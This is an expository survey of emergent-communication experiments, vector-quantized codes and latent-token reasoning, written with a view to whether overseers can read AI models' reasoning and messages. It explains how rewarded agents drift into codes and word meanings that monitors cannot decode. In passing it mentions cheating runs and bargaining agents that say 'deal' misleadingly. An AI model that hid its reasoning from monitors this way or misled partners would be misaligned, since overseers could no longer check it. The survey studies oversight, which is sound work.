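Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested how tightly they had to restrict two agents before an orderly code appeared. The 64 objects in the task covered every combination of four colors, four styles and four shapes. The answerer saw one object. The asker had to find out two of its attributes, such as color and shape, and only the asker knew which two. In each of two rounds, the asker sent a one-symbol question and the answerer sent a one-symbol answer. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

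| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

In all three versions, the agents reached 100% on the objects they had trained on. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. New objects had no code, so the agents usually failed on them.

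The second version had exactly the symbols an orderly code needs, one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value, but the agents still didn't develop one. The meaning of an answer depended on the round and on which pair of attributes the asker wanted. The agents developed an orderly code only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. Even then, the answer "1" meant blue after one question and triangle after another.

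The agents can also succeed without using the concepts that people would use. In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated an earlier experiment with photographs of 463 kinds of things. The sender and receiver both saw two photos, such as a dog and a car, and the sender used one of 100 symbols to indicate which was the target. When the researchers replaced the image data with random numbers, which depicted nothing the sender could name, the agents still picked the right target 95% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

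In another version of the game, each agent saw a different photo of the same kind of thing, which should encourage them to communicate about general concepts. Agents trained on this version still scored 87% when tested on noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that the two agents represented largely the same images as similar, but that these similarities did not closely match those in the image-recognition network that supplied their input. For example, the agents represented two photos of avocados as dissimilar, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. The agents seemed to be comparing low-level features of the two images. When the researchers switched which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed more than 99% of the time.

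Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, help to explain this with a proof about discrimination games in which the sender sees only the target. If there are two candidates and the receiver can learn any strategy, the best code is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_m P(m)^2,$$

where $P(m)$ is the share of inputs that get message $m$. This is the probability that two random inputs have the same message. With 100 symbols in equal use, it is 1%. The receiver then wins whenever the two messages differ and half the time when they don't, or 99.5% of the time. What matters is how evenly the sender uses the symbols. It makes no difference which images share one, so a sender that assigned them to images by lottery could do as well as any other.

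In reconstruction games, by contrast, the receiver has to produce something close to the original, so an optimal code gives similar inputs the same message, at least if numerical distance reflects resemblance. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on images of simple shapes and found a topographic similarity of 0.34 for reconstruction and 0.09 for discrimination. But the less orderly discrimination code worked better on the task its users had trained for, which was finding the target among several candidates. With 41 candidates, the discrimination agents were right 62% of the time and the reconstruction agents 32%. Even in the discrimination code, images with the same message were somewhat more alike than they would have been by chance.

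Invented codes can also lack features that every known human language has, such as the tendency for common words to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, gave a sender 1,000 inputs, some much more frequent than others, and let it write messages of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The most frequent inputs got the longest messages. Weighted by frequency, the average length was 29.4 symbols, while the 1,000 most common English words average 3.7 letters.

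Training doesn't penalize the sender for long messages unless somebody adds a penalty, and long messages help the receiver. Even in untrained receivers, the long messages produced internal states further apart than words from human languages did. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average length fell to 7.2 and frequent inputs got shorter messages, although fewer training runs succeeded. People, by contrast, have to make an effort to speak, which probably helps keep common words short.

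### Whether generalization requires order

The agents in Kottur's experiment handled new objects better as their codes became more orderly. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, by Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), casts doubt on whether this is a general rule. If it were, developers could expect varied tasks to push models toward codes that are easier to analyze. In the 2020 study, agents played reconstruction games with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. The researchers held out 10% of the combinations for testing, so agents might train on blue triangles and red circles but see blue circles only in the test.

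With enough different objects, agents handled new combinations almost perfectly without special restrictions. Kottur's 64 objects may have been too few. The more orderly codes did not generalize better, however. Success on new objects correlated significantly with at least one of three measures of order in only four of the 141 combinations of world size, alphabet and message length tested. In one setting, codes that conveyed more than 98% of new objects correctly had topographic similarities ranging from 0.11 to 0.64.

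In one of those codes, for example, each message used three symbols to describe an object with two attributes. The third symbol mostly gave the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly gave the second. When the researchers kept only the third symbol in place and shuffled the others across messages, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. Keeping only the second symbol gave 68% accuracy on the second attribute. With only the first symbol in place, the receiver got each attribute right just 1% to 3% of the time, but adding it to either of the other symbols raised accuracy on that symbol's attribute to 100%. It seemed to resolve whatever ambiguity the other symbols left. Someone compiling a dictionary one symbol at a time would find most of the meaning in the second and third symbols and might dismiss the first as noise.

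In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) reply that this test was too easy. When researchers hold out combinations at random, every value still appears in many training examples. People can learn a new word from one or two examples and immediately use it in new combinations, and order should help with this kind of learning. So they used objects with two attributes of 100 values each, and included one value in only three training examples. The harder test used the 196 other combinations containing that value.

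On this test, the type of network that Chaabouni's group used scored 0%, even though it got 91% of ordinary new combinations right. A different design with a modified attention mechanism averaged 42%, but its scores varied widely between runs. No code with low topographic similarity did well, but many orderly codes also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that order is necessary for real generalization but not sufficient.

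That conclusion rests on 20 runs of each design, and the network design had a large effect. Even when the researchers wrote perfectly orderly messages by hand, the older type of receiver got only 44% of the hard cases right. The two groups' findings are compatible, since agents can handle new combinations of familiar parts with a tangled code but may need an orderly one when a part is rare. The first finding matters more for monitoring, because it shows that a system's success on new problems is not evidence that an outsider could easily decode its messages.

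### What pushes codes toward order

Limited capacity is the pressure most closely related to the token bottleneck. In Kottur's experiment, fewer symbols helped, but only when combined with the loss of memory. Capacity can't shrink very far, either. In the 2020 experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, an orderly code would have needed only as many possible messages as objects, but in the larger worlds, agents needed more than that to learn at all. The most compact channels that worked had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects, which leaves room for irregular codes.

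Better evidence that new learners favor orderly codes comes from Li and Bowling's *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019). They wrote one perfectly orderly code for 32 colored shapes and made 100 scrambled versions of it. New receivers learned the orderly code much faster. They then let agents invent their own codes, and in half of the experiments they replaced the receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps. After 50 receivers, the average topographic similarity had risen to 0.59. When the same receiver stayed throughout, it fell to 0.51. Both groups succeeded about 97% of the time, so you couldn't tell from the game scores which group's codes were more orderly.

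The effect is modest and depends on how the receivers change. With ten receivers replaced at different times, similarity stayed around 0.56, but replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. One of the best codes from the experiment scored 0.97. The first letter of each message gave the color and the second gave the shape. For example, "cc" meant red circle and "gg" meant yellow square, though a person who saw "cc" wouldn't guess the color or the shape.

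Codes that agents invented showed the same advantage. In 2020, Chaabouni's group froze successful senders and trained new receivers to understand their codes. The receivers learned more orderly codes faster. The correlation between orderliness and learning speed was as high as 0.87, but only 0.35 for receivers with a different network design.

*What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2023) compared neural networks with people, using ten small languages that groups of volunteers had invented to describe moving shapes. When a language was highly structured, people, small recurrent networks and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to coin similar words for scenes they hadn't seen. For one scene, they coined "wef-ks", "wef-kks" and "wef-kks". In a language with little structure, they coined "kokoke", "seefe" and "tik-tik".

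This advantage grows when a code is passed on repeatedly. In iterated learning, each learner's output becomes the next learner's training material. A learner who sees only some of the messages has to guess the rest. If the code is orderly and covers three colors and three shapes, four well-chosen examples are enough to reconstruct the whole code, so it survives. If the code is arbitrary, the learner has to make up the missing messages, and the old ones are lost. Galke and colleagues cite a large body of simulations and experiments with people in which languages became more orderly as learners passed them on. Popular theories of how human language got its structure rely on the same mechanism.

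Auersperger and Pecina suggest that a fully systematic code may require several such pressures acting together, along with a suitable network design. These pressures can all make a code regular, but none gives it words that a person already knows.

### Attempts to decode invented codes

An agent may use different symbols for the same thing, which makes its messages harder to decode. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which two agents had to match a tool to a fruit. Either agent could have the fruit or the tools, and the same agent used different codes for the same meaning depending on its role. Invented codes are sometimes partly systematic. Lazaridou and Baroni also describe an experiment in which the message for pizza was "5261 2250 5211", where 5261 stood for food and 2250 for baked food.

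In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries automatically and tested them by using them. Their sender saw five neighboring numbers from a longer sequence, with the target number blanked out. The receiver saw the whole sequence and had to identify the target. The sender had to describe the target's position, such as "two to the right of 18", in three symbols from an alphabet of 26. All 16 pairs of agents succeeded more than 98% of the time.

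The method looks for symbols that occur with some feature of the situation more often than chance would predict. For a message part $m$ and a feature $f$, it calculates

$$\text{NPMI}(m, f) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(m, f)}{P(m)\,P(f)}}{-\log P(m, f)},$$

which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Parts that score above a threshold go into the dictionary. In one pair's code, a 7 in first position meant "two to the right of" and "0, 2" in the remaining positions meant 18, so the researchers could compose the message "7, 0, 2". In the same dictionary, "18, 18, 18" meant that the target was at the end of the sequence.

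To check the entries, Lipinski and colleagues wrote messages with the dictionaries and sent them to the receivers. This is a stricter test than finding correlations, because it shows whether the receivers use the symbols as the dictionaries define them. When a whole message stood for a special position, such as the end of the sequence, the receivers chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But such messages made up only about 1% of the code. When the researchers built messages from separate parts, the receivers averaged 30%, and the best pair reached 78%. Since the agents succeeded almost every time with their own messages, the dictionaries missed most of what the receivers were using.

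Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm that searches for rules linking symbols to image properties. It collects all the messages about images that share a property, such as containing a circle, and looks for positions where the symbol never changes. It ignores positions where the symbol is the same in every message, whatever the image.

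The algorithm gave its clearest account of the code used by the agents that communicated worst. On drawings of two simple shapes, agents picked the right image only 24% to 36% of the time, and the algorithm found 6 to 10 rules per sender. One pattern indicated that both shapes were filled in but different from each other. For one group of senders, no rule covered the shapes' relative position, so the messages apparently left it out. On real photographs, agents were right about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm still found 12 to 25 rules per sender, but for one sender that the researchers describe, each rule tied a long combination of symbols to a single label, such as "skateboarding", with no parts that a reader could reuse.

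Both methods also require researchers to list the possible meanings in advance. If the agents in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment were comparing textures or brightness, a search for words meaning "dog" or "car" would fail, however many messages the researchers examined.

### How far the analogy reaches

These experiments show that a discrete channel and a reward for success don't produce readable messages. They are weaker evidence about what a language model will do, because the agents start without any human language and their symbols get all their meaning from the game. A language model's tokens, unlike the entries of a learned codebook, have human meanings before reward training begins. The agents are also mostly small recurrent networks that describe simple objects, so their codes may be a poor guide to how a large model would reason through a long problem.

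Another difference is that a reasoning model reads its own chain of thought, so the sender and the receiver are the same network. In Li and Bowling's terms, it never gets a new receiver. A monitor also reads the text, but if the monitor's success doesn't affect the reward, it puts no pressure on the model to keep the text understandable. This setup is closest to the condition in which order declined, although a model that begins with English starts with much more order.

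The starting point matters in the small example with two colors and two shapes because all 24 perfect codes earn the same reward. If the agents already used an orderly code that people could read, they would gain no reward by switching to another perfect code, but they would lose none either. Whether they kept the readable code would then depend on other effects of training, such as a penalty on length or the side effects of learning a new task.

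## Vector quantization and learned symbols

In those games, researchers fixed the list of symbols before training. A network can also learn its own list. In vector quantization, the network computes a vector, then rounds it to the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a list of vectors it learns during training. Most systems that use vector quantization follow the method in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). Some recent reasoning models use codebooks to replace written steps with a few learned symbols, which are discrete but don't come from human language.

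### Rounding a vector

The 2017 system has three parts. An encoder turns an input $x$, such as an image, into a vector $z_e(x)$. A codebook holds $K$ vectors, $e_1$ to $e_K$. A decoder tries to rebuild the input from whichever codebook vector is closest to the encoder's output:

$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2$$

Suppose the codebook has four entries with two numbers each, and the encoder outputs (1.4, 1.2).

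| Entry | Squared distance from (1.4, 1.2) |
|---|---|
| $e_1$ = (0, 0) | 1.4² + 1.2² = 3.40 |
| $e_2$ = (2, 1) | 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40 |
| $e_3$ = (0, 3) | 1.4² + 1.8² = 5.20 |
| $e_4$ = (3, 3) | 1.6² + 1.8² = 5.80 |

The second entry is the closest, so the decoder receives (2, 1). You only need to store the number 2, which takes two bits. Real inputs need many codes. Van den Oord's group turned color images of 128 by 128 pixels into grids of 32 by 32 codes from a codebook of 512. The grids took about 43 times fewer bits than the original images, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier.

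Rounding blocks the learning signal just as choosing a symbol does in a signalling game. The usual solution is the straight-through gradient, which takes the correction computed for the decoder's input and applies it to the encoder's output as if no rounding had happened.

Suppose the decoder would do better if the first number were smaller, and the gradient is (4, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the encoder's output moves to about (1.0, 1.2), which is still closest to $e_2$. A second step of the same size moves it to (0.6, 1.2). Its squared distance is now 1.80 from $e_1$ and 2.00 from $e_2$, so the code changes from 2 to 1. According to *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021), these copied gradients are biased but effective.

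The copying skips the codebook, so the entries need a training signal of their own. The full loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q(x)) + \lVert \text{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \beta \, \lVert z_e(x) - \text{sg}[e_k] \rVert_2^2.$$

Training treats whatever is inside the stop-gradient operator, sg, as a constant. The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input. The second, the codebook loss, pulls the winning entry toward the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output toward the entry, so that the output doesn't grow faster than the codebook can follow. In the example, the codebook loss is 0.40. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the value van den Oord and colleagues used, the commitment loss is 0.10. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the codebook loss moves $e_2$ from (2, 1) to (1.88, 1.04).

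Over many inputs, each codebook vector moves toward the middle of the encoder outputs that round to it. *Generative Models* (2026) says the aim is for each codebook vector to summarize a cluster of these outputs. The loss doesn't require the clusters to match human concepts. One code might cover pictures of dogs and another might cover pictures with a dark upper left corner, if that helps the decoder.

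Codes sometimes capture information people care about, such as the words in speech. Van den Oord's group trained a system on recordings of 109 speakers and compressed the speech by a factor of 64. The rebuilt speech had the same words but a different intonation. The researchers had told the decoder who was speaking, so the codes had to carry less information about the voice. The content of the codes therefore depended partly on what the researchers supplied separately.

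### Codebook collapse

Only the selected entry moves. If $e_4$ had started at (30, 30) while all the encoder's outputs stayed near the origin, it would never have been selected, so it would have stayed where it was, unused. When this happens to many entries, a network with a codebook of 1,024 entries may use only a few dozen. Researchers call this codebook collapse.

One remedy is to initialize the codebook entries by clustering encoder outputs, so that they start near the data. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, do this and also add random noise to each vector before rounding, so that neighboring entries are sometimes chosen. A larger codebook doesn't necessarily help. When they varied the size from 2,500 to 40,000 entries, accuracy on maths problems rose until about 10,000 and then leveled off or fell slightly, probably because many entries were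 hardly used.

Finite scalar quantization has no learned codebook. The network squeezes each number in a short vector into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few fixed levels. Five numbers with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible codes. Because the codes are fixed, none can get stranded, and training needs neither a codebook loss nor a commitment loss. Training still needs the straight-through gradient, and some codes may still go unused.

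These remedies help the network without making its codes easier to understand. If anything, a collapsed codebook is easier for an outsider to study, because the network uses fewer codes.

### What codes inside a language model mean

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tested whether rounding a language model's hidden states makes them easier to interpret. They inserted codebooks into trained transformers, for example one at each attention head. Each codebook replaces the incoming vector with the sum of the $k$ entries closest to it in direction. The researchers then trained the models further to work with the rounded vectors.

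They first used a task where they knew what a good code should represent. An artificial machine moved between 100 states, each with a two-digit name and ten permitted next states, and a small transformer learned to predict the digits. Some codes came to represent individual states. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neurons, set to catch the same share of cases, the figure was 70.5%. When they replaced the active codes with those for another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow that other state.

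The model they analyzed was easier to interpret but performed worse. It used one code at a time in each codebook, and only 64% of the moves it generated were legal, compared with 97% for the original. A version with 128 codes at a time reached 96%, but a reader would have to interpret combinations of 128 codes.

Accuracy fell less on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes active per attention head. The lower figure is about what an ordinary model with 160 million parameters achieves. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months of the year, names beginning with B, and fighting. They could also steer the output by forcing codes to stay active. Forcing the football codes raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%, and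 forcing the video game codes raised the share that mentioned video games from 2.5% to 75%.

Some codes match human concepts and affect what the model writes, but the study doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers chose the ones that looked interpretable. They picked the topic codes from those active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, then checked by hand which seemed to follow a topic. Even a code that matches a concept can be misleading at individual tokens. One code for fighting could respond to the word "the" and not to "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at neighboring words and retrieves it later through attention.

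Discrete codes are easier to study than continuous vectors. A code is either active or not, so an overseer can list every passage where it appears, count how often it appears in different situations, and swap it for another to see what changes. With continuous vectors, the overseer first has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same.

Counting how often a code appears can help detect misbehavior even if nobody can translate the code. If a code appears in one in a thousand normal runs but in a third of the runs where a model is known to have cheated, it would make a decent alarm. But someone must already have identified the cheating runs, and the alarm might miss a new kind of cheating that uses other codes. A monitor that reads English can recognize misbehavior that nobody has catalogued, because it can use the ordinary meanings of the words.

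### Quantized messages between agents

Rounding can also replace REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax, the two training methods for signalling games. In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022) had the sender produce a vector, typically of 100 numbers, and rounded each number to one of ten evenly spaced levels. In one game, the receiver had to find a customer's question to a bank among 77 candidates. It succeeded 98.9% of the time with rounded messages and 6.8% with Gumbel-softmax. For 1,001 different questions, the rounding senders produced 1,001 different messages, while the Gumbel-softmax senders produced at most 116.

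Better performance doesn't mean that the messages were easier to read. In most of these experiments, Carmeli and colleagues rounded the vectors only after training, and the agents did about as well as with the original vectors. If a private code works about as well after rounding as before, it's hard to see how rounding could have given it a human meaning. Rounding also hardly limited the number of possible messages, since 100 numbers with ten levels each allow 10¹⁰⁰. In a game with simple objects, two levels per number were enough if the message had 50 numbers. The researchers measured success and the number of distinct messages but left out topographic similarity, the usual measure of order, because it didn't track success well.

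The same group later studied order directly in *CTD* ("Composition through Decomposition"; Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026). They gave agents a learned codebook and trained them in two stages. In the first, the sender saw several objects that shared exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and had to describe that concept with one code. In the second, it had to combine codes to describe concepts that hadn't appeared together in training.

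The next table compares agents that went through both stages with agents that skipped the first. "Match" measures how well the codes correspond one-to-one to human concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Accuracy without first stage | Match without | Accuracy with first stage | Match with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects with five attributes | 25% | 0.25 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pictures of colored shapes | 26% | 0.47 | 99% | 1.00 |
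| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 0.58 | 81% | 0.95 |
| Five attributes encoded as QR codes | 98% | 0.17 | 95% | 0.17 |

Both groups had a discrete codebook, so discreteness can't explain the improvement. On the artificial objects, agents that had completed only the first stage also described new combinations perfectly, with no training on combinations. The first stage worked because the researchers sorted the examples by human concepts. When the sender saw only one object at a time and had to guess which property mattered, the measures of order fell to nearly random levels. The researchers also set the number of codes equal to the number of concepts, and the length of each message equal to the number of concepts in the description.

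The QR code results show that agents can succeed using symbols that are hard to read. The QR codes contained the same kind of information as the artificial objects, but the parts of each image didn't correspond to the attributes. Agents identified 98% of the QR codes using symbols that barely matched those attributes. Results on real photographs were also less orderly, which suggests that the method may be hard to extend to situations where nobody can isolate the concepts in advance.

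Carmeli and colleagues contrast their work with a 2022 study by Tucker and others, whose agents also communicated through a codebook. Tucker and colleagues found a human-like balance between the complexity of the messages and how much they conveyed, but didn't measure whether the codes combined systematically. A code can resemble human language in its overall statistics without having parts that a person could learn to read.

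### Reasoning in learned symbols

Written reasoning is slow and expensive, which gives developers a reason to try learned symbols instead. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separately trained encoder to compress each stretch of 16 text tokens into one code from a codebook of 1,024. It replaces the beginning of each written solution with these codes, leaves the rest as text, and trains a language model on the result. It varies the length of the replaced part at random, from 0 to 256 tokens, so that the model gets used to the codes alongside familiar words.

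This improved accuracy and saved tokens. Across seven sets of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 37.9%, and its responses became about a tenth shorter. The average token saving over three model sizes was 17%. When the researchers replaced all the written reasoning with codes, however, the same model's accuracy fell to 15.0%. Su and colleagues think that keeping some text helps the model connect the new symbols to what it learned in pretraining.

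Chang's group replaces all of the written reasoning with discrete codes. They turn the text into an image, pass it through an encoder designed for reading documents, and round the results to entries in a codebook of 10,000. A language model then learns to generate these codes as if they were extra words in its vocabulary. On a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-4B used an average of 6.5 codes instead of 120 tokens. It got 62.2% right, compared with 83.1% with written reasoning and 27.4% with no reasoning.

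Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, don't use vector quantization. They add 64 new tokens with random embeddings and let training find a use for them. The process has three steps:

1. The model sees a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. The positions of the new tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the new tokens' positions.
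2. The researchers remove the written solution. The model generates its own string of new tokens from the question and trains on that string together with the correct answer. They alternate the first two steps three times.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good answers. The model may use only the 64 new tokens for its reasoning, and at most 128 of them in a row.

The resulting reasoning might begin "C AE F A BB D", but it is nearly as effective as English. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% when reasoning in these symbols, compared with 92.6% for a version trained to reason in words. It did slightly better than that version on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

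| Method | Symbols available | Test | Accuracy with words | Accuracy with symbols | Tokens with words | Tokens with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 1,024, mixed with text | Seven maths sets | 33.4% | 37.9% | 579 | 514 |
| Chang and colleagues | 10,000 | Grade-school maths | 83.1% | 62.2% | 120 | 6.5 |
| Ramji and colleagues | 64 | MATH-500 | 92.6% | 90.8% | 1,671 | 144 |

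(Chang's group counts only reasoning tokens, while the other two count the whole response. The models and tests differ too, so the rows don't rank the methods.)

The model's accuracy depends on the sequence of new tokens, so they aren't just filler like a row of dots. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the model answered, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the same as before any of this training. Cutting the reasoning off after 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6%. But some of the reasoning may still not be visible in the tokens, because the model can also attend to the hidden states at those positions when it answers. Shuffling disturbs both, so we can't tell from this test how much of the reasoning the symbols alone contain.

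The researchers also found that a few tokens became very common while most stayed rare, roughly as words do in natural language. They interpret this as a sign that the model learned meaningful concepts. This is weak evidence, because it only shows that the model uses some tokens more than others. When they skipped the first two steps and used only reinforcement learning, the frequencies also became uneven, though less like those of a language, and the model did no better than before training.

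### Translating the symbols back

Ramji's group suggests that the new tokens could be useful for monitoring, but recommends the method for settings where people don't need to read the reasoning. Su's group answers the safety concern more directly. Its system for compressing text into codes includes a decoder that turns the codes back into text, which an overseer could read.

The translation may contain more information than the code. A choice among 1,024 codes conveys 10 bits, while 16 tokens at 17 bits each could convey up to 272. Predictable text conveys much less than that, but the decoder still has to fill in whatever the code leaves out, and it also receives the question as input. It could therefore produce a sensible sentence based mostly on the question and only partly on the model's reasoning.

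Chang's examples contain errors of this kind. In a problem about James, who runs 60-meter sprints, the decoded reasoning gives his weekly total as 540 miles instead of meters. In another, Eliza becomes Ethan and her overtime becomes "extra comic pays". The arithmetic leads to the right answer both times, and Chang and colleagues consider the mistakes inconsequential. That is reasonable for homework problems, but monitoring an agent may require knowing whose account it plans to access or how much money it plans to move.

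Part of Chang's training is the closest thing to a reading test in this work. A second language model receives the question and the decoded reasoning, and the first model earns extra reward if the second answers correctly. This reward also made the first model more accurate, and a related model scored 63.3% on the grade-school problems with it and 59.6% without it. But the second model might solve an easy problem from the question alone, and the decoded reasoning can lead to the right answer while leaving out a hint that influenced the first model.

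A decoder could also go out of date. It learns what the codes mean from the written solutions in its training data. If reward training later changed how the model uses a code, the decoder might keep printing the old translation, just as fluently as before. Overseers could check for this by swapping codes, as Tamkin's group did with topics. If one code translates as "5 × 12" and another as "5 × 15", replacing the first with the second should change the model's answer to match. If the answer stays the same, either the model wasn't using that step or the translation is wrong.

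## How human language changes when models are trained by reward

Reward training can change how a model uses ordinary words, just as it can change how it uses a learned code. Researchers call this language drift, and they study it in models that first learned to write from people and were then rewarded for completing a task. These models choose from the same fixed list of words before and after reward training, so if their words stop making sense, using discrete tokens wasn't enough to keep them understandable.

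One of the first cases, from Facebook's research lab, is *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which trained small recurrent networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each side, but neither side could see how the other valued them. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then one network practiced against another, with its score as the reward.

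When the researchers let both networks learn during practice, the dialogue diverged from human language, so they froze one of the two. They also gave the learning network one update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. With these precautions, the agents could negotiate with people in English. In the summer of 2017, news stories exaggerated the paper's account, claiming that engineers had shut down two chatbots that had invented a secret language.

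The rewarded network beat a network trained only to imitate, averaging 7.1 points to 4.2. It scored 4.3 against people, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7, because people more often walked away from it without a deal. It also became slightly worse at predicting human messages, which could reflect a different bargaining strategy as much as worse English.

A version that also planned ahead still wrote in English, but it no longer used "deal" to mean that it accepted an offer. It would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that opened this way usually came near the end, and the partner rarely kept negotiating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to predict that its offer would be accepted if it began this way.

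### Measuring drift in a translation game

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a task where the right message is known, whereas in a negotiation it's hard to say what a message should have been. One network translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first network's reward is the log-probability that the second gives to the correct German caption. The second network learns too. Neither network is rewarded for the English itself, but people have written English versions of the same captions, so the researchers could check the English against them at any time.

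They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a text's word sequences match a human reference, from 0 to 100.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn from reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward plus a bonus for plausible English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Reward plus bonuses for plausible English and for matching the image | 24.8 | 28.1 |

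With reward alone, the German improved while the English became garbled. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and kept repeating "table". The second network turned this into good German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. In one training run, "punk" came to mean "child". The first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so this meaning must have developed during the game.

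Grammar deteriorated more than content. On transcripts of talks, the network trained on reward alone produced the word "to" in 22% of the cases where the human version had it, compared with 62% for the network trained with both bonuses. For nouns, the figures were 38% and 43%. The network that received the output in training needed the words for what was in the picture, but could mostly do without the small grammatical ones.

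*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) classifies several kinds of language drift, and *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives examples. In structural drift, the grammar degrades, so "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when "an old teaching" refers to an old man. In functional drift, the language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one trade and then makes another.

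A monitor can still understand "is cat?". The change in the meaning of "punk" is a bigger problem, because a reader who doesn't know about it will misunderstand the sentence without noticing. Functional drift may be the hardest to detect from the text, since every sentence can be good English.

### Why reward leaves meaning free to move

As the signalling games showed, a reward for success is the same for a readable code as for any other code that works equally well. If we swapped "punk" and "child" in the first network's messages and changed the second network to match, every caption would earn the same reward as before.

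Word use first starts to change partly because the starting language is never perfect for the task. Lee's networks had trained on talks but had to describe pictures, so changing what they wrote could improve their results a lot, and many of the useful changes led away from English. Chance also matters. Lu and colleagues ran a simple game in which each value of each property had one correct word. For one value, the sender's most likely choice was at first the correct word, number 22, but word 21 gradually replaced it during reward training.

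Freezing the reader removes this freedom, because writing "punk" for "child" immediately lowers the reward if the second network can't change. This is why freezing one of the negotiators helped Lewis and colleagues. But a frozen reader only preserves the meanings that affect its responses, and some of those responses differ from a person's. For example, Lewis and colleagues' planning agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitation network than on people.

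A reasoning model reads its own chain of thought, so its reader can't be frozen during training. Each update changes both how the model writes and how it reads, as in the setup where Lewis's group saw the dialogue diverge from human language. The comparison is imperfect because Lee's translators were tiny networks with poor English. A current model has learned from a huge amount of human text and would have to unlearn much more before it used "child" to mean something else.

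### Ways to hold the words in place

The most common remedy is to charge the model for leaving its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added such a penalty when training language models on human judgments, partly to keep their text coherent and on topic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in this form:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, \; y \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ r(x, y) - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

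Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's response and $r$ the reward. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a copy from before the reward training. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price. In practice, the penalty for each token is about

$$\beta \log \frac{p}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the token and $q$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it.

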